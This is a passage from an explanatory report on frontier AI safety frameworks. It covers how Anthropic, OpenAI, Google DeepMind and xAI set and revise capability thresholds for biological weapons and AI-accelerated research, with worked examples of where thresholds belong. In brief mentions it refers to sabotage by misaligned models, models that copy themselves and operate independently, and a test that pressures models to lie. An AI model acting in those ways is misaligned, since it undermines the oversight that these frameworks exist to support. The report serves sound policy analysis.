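| Subject | One released model | The company's rate of progress and expected models |
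| Conclusion | Threshold not met, with uncertainty | Threshold met |

The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects. METR (2026) had drawn a similar distinction in September when it tested Claude Opus 5.5, asking separately whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Still, anyone who read only the system card would have thought Anthropic was below the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's website.

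There is good reason to act on expectations here, because a new model's test scores reflect research done months earlier, so a trend in scores shows an acceleration late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. In most risk areas, detecting a danger one generation late leaves one model with too little protection. But if each generation takes half as long as the last, developers could finish two more in the time they expected to spend on one.

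Other people can't check a determination based on forecasts without seeing the forecasts. Anthropic did not let METR publish some material, including forecasts for future models. The prospectus also doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. An outsider can compare METR's estimate of about 2 with the policy and find the determination reasonable, but can't tell whether Anthropic expects a pace slightly above the threshold or far above it.

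If the forecast proves too high, Anthropic will have acted early on measures that it mostly wanted anyway. At this threshold, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI systems check the logs for threats, and test its models' alignment more thoroughly. It had already launched the security projects by April. A forecast that is too low would be worse, because by the time Anthropic acted, AI systems might be doing much of the research it uses to judge whether its models are safe.

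## How safety frameworks set capability thresholds

Anthropic could use its overall pace of progress to judge whether it has reached its threshold for AI research. For weapons and cyberattacks, developers mostly test one model at a time, and they can rarely test the harm itself. Instead, they choose a harm to prevent, identify an ability that would make it more likely, and measure something related to that ability.

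### From a threat to a safeguard

The procedure has roughly six steps. For known biological weapons, it works like this:

1. The developer describes a threat scenario, such as a small group with undergraduate science training trying to make a weapon.
2. It names a capability threshold, here the ability to give such a group significant help.
3. It chooses proxy tests, which measure part of the ability or something similar to it, such as knowledge of virology.
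4. It sets an early-warning level, a lower result at which it begins closer testing or prepares safeguards.
5. Senior staff decide whether to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.
6. The developer applies safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

Many of the proxy tests are benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the biological tests in developers' model cards and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks let evaluators compare models over time and between companies. But they mostly measure whether a model can supply the right plan, not whether a person could carry it out in a laboratory.

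The right early-warning level depends on how quickly models could reach the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer of six times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its methods could not give confident predictions. It replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further training would change the results. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but noted that it might need numerical predictions later. A fixed buffer protects much less when the response curve is steep, because models can go from well below the threshold to well above it in a single release.

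### Four frameworks compared

| Framework | Biological threshold | Early warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Help for people with basic training; substitution for scarce experts | No fixed level; risk reports every three to six months | A company plan, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High: help for novices; Critical: help for experts with new threats | Automated tests with preset scores that prompt closer study | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
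| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds to severe expected harm | Alert levels on tests, and lower warning levels for some risks | A reasoned safety case before release |
| xAI (August 2025) | A limit on how often the model answers restricted requests | None separate from the limit | Release only if the model stays under the limit |

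OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds used to be close equivalents. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forum post about the 2025 versions, matches them level by level. At the lower level, a model substantially helps novices obtain dangerous weapons, and at the higher one it substantially helps experts develop new threats. Since then, Anthropic has changed its higher threshold so that a model has to replace experts, while OpenAI's definition still counts helping them. (OpenAI's cyber thresholds have the same High and Critical levels.)

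xAI chose numbers. Its August 2025 framework required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, and to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. Anyone with the same questions can check such limits. But the first limit applies to a model with its safeguards switched on, so it measures how often the safeguards fail and gives no indication of how dangerous the answers would be. If a model answers 5% of restricted requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. The other three frameworks describe abilities in words, which are closer to the harm but leave more room to argue about whether a model has them.

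### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

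A model meets CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can functionally substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing them. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. With the model, the team could complete a whole project that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023, so help that other recent models already provide still counts.

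This wording dates from May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April, had defined the threshold differently.

| | April 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Substitutes for scarce experts |
| Example of an attacker | Moderately resourced team with expert backing | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs |
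| Potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not stated | A world with the best models of 2023 |

The new version covers less severe catastrophes than the old one but requires more of the model. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision. But the two versions could easily lead to different verdicts on the same model. After the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, though it thought the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Under the April wording, that finding would have largely met the threshold, leaving mainly the question of whether the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19.

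Mowshowitz considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario. The definition can miss cases like the worked example of expert uplift in biology, where a model that raises an expert team's chance of success from 16% to 40% replaces nobody but makes the team much more dangerous. Still, the new wording is more specific than the old phrase "significantly help", which could cover almost any good research tool. Evaluators can at least look for particular things that a specialist does and the model can't.

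The safeguards Anthropic plans for CB-2 are also much weaker than those it recommends to the industry. For CB-1, it expects to meet the standard it recommends, which is that using or stealing the model should not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For CB-2, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, which would probably require security near the second-highest of RAND's five levels. But Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

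### What a test result can prove

An easy test can show that a model is safe more convincingly than it can show that a model is dangerous. Someone who can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to design a virus, but most people who can answer them couldn't design one either.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass a test 99% of the time. The table shows how the result should change the evaluator's estimate, depending on how often models without the ability also pass.

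| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 98% | 5% | 10% |

In the first row, a model that fails the test almost certainly lacks the ability, but a model that passes is still unlikely to have it. The second row describes a saturated test, which nearly every model passes, so a pass doesn't change the evaluator's estimate. The developer can no longer use the test to argue that a model is safe, and passing it never proved that a model was dangerous.

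A test that only dangerous models could pass would show whether a model is dangerous. Cybersecurity nearly has such a test, because evaluators can have a model attack a realistic simulated network from start to finish. The equivalent in biology would be making a weapon. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability is harder to observe and measure than cyber ability, and warns that developers and governments may have to improvise when a model acquires that biological ability.

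*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) identifies a further bias that comes from the threshold's definition. Evaluators need evidence about the whole project to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but they can conclude that it has not if just one part is missing or uncertain. This makes them more likely to reach a verdict of "not crossed", even if everyone involved is honest.

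This lean is partly justified. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a model can do each of five independent parts of a project should be only 59% sure that it can do all five. But attackers don't need the model to do everything, since a skilled team may be able to do the missing part itself. The post proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding lower warning levels tied to results that a developer can collect, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model or how many of its mistakes they have to correct. Evidence about one part of the project would then be enough to require stronger protection, and the developer would have to justify not acting on it. The post does not specify what the levels should be, which is the hardest question.

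### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy in February 2026, it called this problem the "zone of ambiguity". It said its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results.

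Anthropic first ran into this difficulty in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower biological threshold, so it turned on the stricter safeguards, including filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic describes this decision as precautionary. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without definite evidence that the agent could help novices in this way.

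The higher threshold followed the same pattern in 2026. Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5, the version for general use. By November it had settled on two levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

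Acting before the evidence is clear makes sense when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. It also means the developer decides case by case when safeguards begin, rather than relying on the threshold, and outsiders have to judge whether those decisions were sound.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but they found that this conclusion relied mostly on expert opinion. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons, so one or two different opinions could change the overall assessment. In one automated test, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's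 ability. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of the biological and chemical evidence, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to study other risks.

### From fixed levels to risk reports

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy paired each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards, which were meant to reduce risk to acceptable levels, according to the 2025 version. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what later models would require.

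Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept capability thresholds but stopped attaching a fixed list of future controls to each one. Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in risk reports every three to six months. These cover what its models can do, who might misuse them, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. Anthropic also has to explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

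A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals and dates. Anthropic grades itself on these but does not treat them as hard commitments. In October, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced that the company had met one goal almost three months early. The company had built an automated system to find ways around its biological filters and compared the system with the outsiders it pays to do the same work.

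Risk reports can reveal failures that a list of required safeguards would hide. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, disclosed in the August report. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A reader who checked only which safeguards Anthropic had adopted would have assumed the filters were in place the whole time.

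The reports also give outsiders an argument to criticise. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its verdict on automated research. Anthropic does not have to act on such criticism. Its policy requires an outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or when a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and omits information important for judging the risk. Even then, the reviewer can publish objections but can't stop a release.

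### Whether the new policy is a weaker promise

Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. He reasons that a promise made in advance is most useful when keeping it is inconvenient, because that is when a company has the strongest incentive to make an exception. He expects Anthropic and its competitors to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but he wants much stronger justification than they now give, especially when a decision is pending.

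Anthropic's policy changes in 2026 partly support this objection. Five versions of the policy took effect between February and July. After the February rewrite, the company revised the AI research threshold twice and the higher biological threshold once. Some of these changes made the wording clearer, and the company published all of them. But people outside Anthropic can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company, particularly when models are already close to the threshold.

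Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made mostly good decisions about what to release, and he expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold. He was sceptical of risk reports until he saw how much they disclosed. His objection therefore mainly concerns cases where a company has poor judgement or close competitors.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to add safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. A single company may also be unable to put the stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic quotes RAND's view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will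 probably need help from national security agencies. The company therefore separated what it expects to do alone from what it thinks everyone should do, and says it can't commit to the second on its own.

This argument is strongest for misuse of released models, because withholding a model reduces the danger only slightly if attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. It is weaker for harm from systems a company uses internally, because the company can remove that source of harm by pausing their use, whatever its competitors do. Every developer can also use the argument as an excuse, so if all of them accept it, none will stop first. OpenAI's framework, too, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

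Anthropic makes two promises to delay that depend on its competitors. First, if it has, or will soon have, a model over its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them.

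Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. Neither condition covers the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and some of them have weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic does not commit to a delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider one. It used this discretion when it paused general releases in November, and it can also choose to resume them.

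Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants governments to impose some of the limits that companies won't accept alone. His proposed principles for legislation include outside testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such rules would answer the collective-action argument, because a company that slowed down would no longer fall behind one that didn't.

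### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require developers to have thresholds without saying where those should be. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds, which may be tiered, for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers still have to work out which abilities would make such an incident likely enough to count as a catastrophic risk.

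The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has more specific requirements. For each major risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based at least partly on capability, including one that the model has not yet reached. This makes developers plan beyond their current model. But an ability that is measurable in principle can still fall into Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, so it may remain unclear whether a model has reached a tier.

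Laws tend to define which companies they cover by training compute and money, which are far easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) took this approach in June, proposing rules that would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It added that a capability threshold might become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

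The frameworks were still imprecise in late 2025, when the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. They scored between 8% and 35%. Most set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability level at which the company would pause development. A framework combining the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%.

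## Where to draw the line if danger comes in a step, and if it rises gradually

Most safety frameworks don't explain why their capability thresholds are where they are. The right place for a threshold depends on how harm changes with capability, so this section compares the decision when harm arrives in a step with the same decision when harm rises gradually.

### One decision, two curves

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to apply a set of safeguards to each new model. The safeguards cost 9 units, which covers everything from engineering time to legitimate requests that they block by mistake. They prevent 90% of the model's *expected harm*, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added together. If expected harm is H, the safeguards save 0.9 × H, so they pay for themselves once H exceeds 10. (The numbers are invented. Harm and cost use the same units,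 and both apply to one model for as long as it is in use.)

If danger comes in a step, harm is zero below a certain level of capability and 1,000 above it. The developer doesn't know that level, but its best guess is a capability of 10, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Expected harm is 1,000 times the chance that the model has passed the step. Safeguards are worthwhile once expected harm exceeds 10, which happens when that chance exceeds 1%. The chance is 1% at 2.33 standard deviations below the best guess, or a capability of about 7.7.

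If danger rises gradually, expected harm is zero up to a capability of 5 and then rises by 10 for each unit above that. It reaches 10 at a capability of 6, so safeguards are worth using above 6.

| Capability | Chance of having passed the step | Expected harm with a step | Expected harm with a gradual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.03 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.13% | 1.3 | 20 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 23 | 30 |
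| 9 | 16% | 159 | 40 |
| 10 | 50% | 500 | 50 |
| 12 | 98% | 977 | 70 |

Actual harm jumps from 0 to 1,000, but expected harm in the third column rises smoothly because the developer doesn't know where the step is, and each gain in capability makes it a little more likely that the model has passed it. The developer should therefore act well before capability reaches 10, its best guess for the step. Safeguards are already worth having at 7.7, even though there is a 99% chance that they are still unnecessary.

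The less the developer knows, the earlier it should act. Safeguards would be worth applying from about 5.3 if the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, and from about 8.8 if it were 0.5. The right point to apply them depends on small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. A developer that sees even a 1% chance that it has misunderstood the danger and is already past the step should apply the safeguards now, regardless of its test results.

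In practice, developers don't know which curve they face. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. If the developer in the example considered the two curves equally likely, safeguards would be justified from about 6.9.

### Mistakes, studies and tiers

Expected harm rises smoothly in both cases, but responding late causes a much greater loss if danger comes in a step. The table gives the expected loss from making the wrong decision instead of the right one, for models at various distances from the level where safeguards become worthwhile.

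| Mistake | Loss with a step | Loss with a gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards applied 1 unit too early | 8.6 | 9 |
| Safeguards missing 1 unit past the level | 74 | 9 |
| Safeguards missing 2 units past the level | 326 | 18 |
| Safeguards missing 3 units past the level | 666 | 27 |

Acting too early never loses more than the 9 units spent on safeguards. The loss of 74 for a developer that acts one unit late is an average of two very different results, a 91% chance of saving 9 units and a 9% chance of losing 891. Most developers in that position would see nothing go wrong and might conclude that their threshold was safe. If danger rises gradually, small harms appear early and can serve as a warning, but if it comes in a step, there may be no warning before the catastrophe.

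Finding the exact level is also worth more if there is a step. Suppose a study could locate the step. For a model at 7.7, the study would be worth 8.9 units, almost the full cost of the safeguards, because it would have a 99% chance of showing that the developer could do without them. For a model at 9, it would still be worth 7.6 units. Suppose instead that danger rises gradually, and is equally likely to start rising at 4 or at 6. A study that found which is right would be worth 4.5 units for a model at 6, but nothing for a model below 5 or above 7, because the developer would make the same decision whatever the study found.

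Expensive research, such as a large laboratory trial, is therefore easier to justify where developers suspect that danger comes in a step. But it is less useful if it takes too long. Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

The shape of the curve also affects whether a framework needs one threshold or several. Suppose upgrading to stronger safeguards raises their total cost from 9 units to 18 and the share of harm prevented from 90% to 99%. The upgrade is worth the extra 9 units once expected harm exceeds 100. If danger comes in a step, that happens at a capability of about 8.7, only 1 above the first threshold. A single release could pass both thresholds, so the developer should have the stronger safeguards ready from the start. If danger rises gradually, the upgrade isn't worthwhile until capability reaches 15, which is 9 above the first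 threshold. Separate tiers then make more sense, because the developer has time to build and test the stronger safeguards and would waste money by applying them early.

### A margin for growth and weak testing

So far, the developer has known exactly how capable its model is at all times. Real developers test at intervals, and their tests may not bring out everything a model can do. The test result that triggers safeguards therefore has to be lower than the level at which safeguards start to pay:

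trigger = danger level − growth − shortfall

The danger level is the capability at which safeguards become worthwhile. Growth is the most that capability could rise before the developer has tested again and put safeguards in place. The shortfall is the most that the tests could underestimate the model's capability. If growth is 1.5 units and the shortfall is 0.5, the trigger is a test result of 5.7 if danger comes in a step and 4 if it rises gradually.

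Without this margin, a model could be two units past the danger level before the developer responded. The expected loss would then be 326 if danger comes in a step and 18 if it rises gradually, so a developer that suspects a step has much more reason to set a wide margin. The formula will usually give a wider margin than needed, because the largest growth and the largest shortfall will rarely occur together.

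A longer interval between assessments can reduce the shortfall by giving teams time to improve their tests, but it also increases growth. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months of post-training improvements to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods. At the pace of 15.7 points a year on Anthropic's capability index before Mythos Preview, the extra three months add about 4 points of growth. The longer interval lowers the total margin only if better tests reduce the shortfall by more than that. Using an average pace can also underestimate growth, since the index rose by about 8 points in two months in early 2026.

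When developers measure the margin in training compute, they have to multiply the growth between assessments by the elicitation shortfall instead of adding the two. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold margin in effective compute, and the company reassessed its models after each fourfold increase. That left room for a shortfall equivalent to only 1.5 times the compute. AISI estimates that good elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more compute, which suggests that poor elicitation could use up the whole margin. Fourfold growth and a fivefold shortfall would require a twentyfold margin.

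Anthropic's actual shortfall may have been much smaller. The company acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, but it thought this was unlikely to have led it to substantially underestimate its models. Testing a model without the software its users will have can also underestimate its capabilities. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose AI, asks developers to consider the other software a model may become part of and the computing power available when it runs.

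Google has used a margin of this kind. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed Google's early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach the capability threshold itself, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

In the worked example, the developer first decided how much expected harm justifies safeguards, then found the capability level at which each curve reaches that amount. The limit of 10 is a *risk threshold*, a limit stated directly in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. The developer derived the two capability thresholds, 7.7 and 6, from that limit.

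Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then estimate the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The company would base its decisions mainly on this capability threshold, because testers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate its risk.

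Other industries apply risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries with two limits like these, operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

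AI developers have few past incidents from which to estimate such probabilities, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. The worked example supports that caution. Doubling the standard deviation moved the threshold for a step from 7.7 to 5.3, and nobody could say with confidence which standard deviation was right.

Even a rough risk threshold gives a company a common unit for checking that its thresholds for biology and for cyberattacks allow similar amounts of risk. It also makes the company consider likelihood. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. OpenAI's framework has only part of what the researchers recommend. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of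 billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the company doesn't explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Readers can't tell how probable such harm would be at either capability threshold.

A risk threshold also needs a baseline. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the increase in risk that a model causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that if developers measure the increase relative to earlier AI models, they can gradually come to treat intolerable risks as normal.

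A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can miss a gradual rise in danger. Suppose each release on the gradual curve gains 0.9 units of capability, which adds 9 to expected harm, and the developer applies safeguards only if a release adds more than 10. After ten releases, expected harm has gone from 0 to 90, and the developer has never applied the safeguards. Under the same rule, the developer would apply them on the step curve, where a release that raises capability from 7.7 to 8.6 adds about 70 to expected harm. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 one in Anthropic's higher biological threshold, avoids the problem.

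### Refusing a release or arguing each case

Safeguards in the example let through 10% of the harm. If society won't accept more than 10 units of remaining harm, the developer has to stop releasing models once expected harm without safeguards exceeds 100, unless better safeguards become available. Expected harm passes 100 at about 8.7 if danger comes in a step and at 15 if it rises gradually.

Newman and colleagues argue for limits of this kind, which they call intolerable risk thresholds. They want wide safety margins, and they want companies to be prepared to withhold a model, because safeguards are often not robust enough to be the only defence. They also object to companies setting the limits for risks that everyone else bears. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to decide how much AI risk is tolerable, as independent institutions do for food safety and medicine.

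Having an independent body set a threshold makes it more legitimate, but doesn't make the curve easier to estimate. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the best claim to define acceptable risk, but point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about possible attackers. An independent body would need both kinds of information.

Anthropic's move from fixed lists of controls to arguments about overall risk suits danger that rises gradually. The company had already concluded in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and it wants governments to adopt a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as risk increases. An argument can also cover things that a test score leaves out, such as how well potential targets can defend themselves. But Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree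 widely about what makes a good risk assessment.

Regulators face a similar choice between specific rules and general principles. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain that rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The researchers recommend starting mostly with principles and adding more rules as knowledge improves. This depends on regulators and other outsiders closely supervising how companies apply the principles. A voluntary framework usually has much less supervision, so the case for flexibility is weaker there.

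### Whether a threshold on a gradual curve is arbitrary

If harm rises gradually, a model at 5.9 has an expected harm of 9 and a model at 6.1 has an expected harm of 11. Requiring safeguards only for the second can seem arbitrary, since harm doesn't jump at 6.

The objection is correct about the exact position, since a threshold of 6.2 instead of 6 would add at most 1.8 units of loss on any model. But a threshold of 15 would be a serious mistake, because a model just below it would cause about 81 units of avoidable loss. The curve narrows the choice to a small range, and within that range, picking a point and keeping to it matters more than which point the developer picks.

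Without a fixed threshold, the developer has to decide again at every release whether to add safeguards, and waiting for one more release always seems to add little harm. Suppose each release gains half a unit of capability, which raises the loss from going without safeguards by 4.5 units. Ten releases after capability reaches 6, it is at 11, and the loss is 45 units.

A threshold set in advance prevents this drift. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have estimated it, so they should decide what is acceptable beforehand. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same reason for the predefined risk tiers in the EU's code of practice. Companies choose their own tiers, but they can't change how much risk they tolerate just before a release.

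The same commitment helps if danger comes in a step, because experience can then be misleading. A developer that passes 7.7 without safeguards will probably see no harm from its next two releases, and each harmless release makes it easier to argue for waiting.

A fixed threshold also lets outsiders check how close a company is to it. METR could compare its figure of 1.97 with the doubling in Anthropic's AI research threshold. If the policy had required only a convincing argument, METR could have disputed it but could not have said how close the company was. Even a numerical threshold is hard to check when the evidence is secret, as with the forecasts behind Anthropic's November determination.

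Vague thresholds lose much of this advantage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that companies often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. A model could be below a threshold for automating attacks when a novice uses it and above it when an expert does, so a company could defend either conclusion.

Fixing the limit also gives companies a stronger incentive to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use more outside assessors, or ask different people to estimate the risk at different stages of an attack. That would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the total below the limit.

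### When companies revise thresholds as they approach them

None of this works if a company can change the threshold whenever a model gets close, which is Mowshowitz's complaint. He doubts that companies can keep if-then commitments at all.

Anthropic's former AI research thresholds are a good test of this complaint. The lower one applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, it published a new policy without that threshold.

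The timing supports the complaint, but Anthropic's actions were more cautious than its verdict. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised such reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In July, it also changed the remaining AI research threshold so that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, even under this narrower wording.

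*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI commentary by Williams and Freund, describes how crossing a higher threshold under the old policy could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Several tiers, each with smaller consequences, would weaken this incentive, which is an argument for using them even if danger comes in a step.

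Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, but came to see it more positively. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and later had to pause, they reasoned, it could have either fallen behind its competitors or used an exception in the old policy that let it proceed when competitors lacked similar safeguards. They thought the exception would encourage the company to understate how much risk it was adding, and preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that the decision makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

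They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. Anthropic paused general releases in November, which suggests that a company can be cautious without a binding threshold, though this is only one case.

Developers have good reasons to revise a threshold when the evidence changes. If a study halved the standard deviation in the worked example, the right threshold for a step would rise from 7.7 to 8.8. If it showed that the step was probably at 9 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 6.7. A developer that kept the threshold at 7.7 would waste money on safeguards in the first case and leave dangerous models without them in the second.

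Anthropic made a change of this kind in 2024. Its first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. The company later decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify those safeguards and should prompt more testing instead. Even Mowshowitz accepts some loosening, because companies that could never relax a rule would have to avoid setting strict ones.

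Good evidence can justify raising a threshold as well as lowering it, so outsiders can't judge a revision by its direction alone. A change is more credible if the company publishes the evidence and makes the change long before any model is close to the threshold. A company could apply stricter thresholds immediately but looser ones only to models whose training has not yet started. Anthropic's policy has no such delay. Its board has to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so a looser threshold could apply to a model already under evaluation.

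## What follows if harm reaches a ceiling

A developer may want to drop a threshold on the grounds that better models no longer make a particular harm more likely. Whether that is safe depends on how likely the harm is at the ceiling.

If the ceiling is high, current models are good enough for most attempts to succeed. A stronger model adds little risk to each attempt, but the existing risk remains. If the ceiling is low, most attempts fail however good the model is, because another obstacle blocks them. The risk is small for now, but it can rise quickly if that obstacle disappears, even without a new model.

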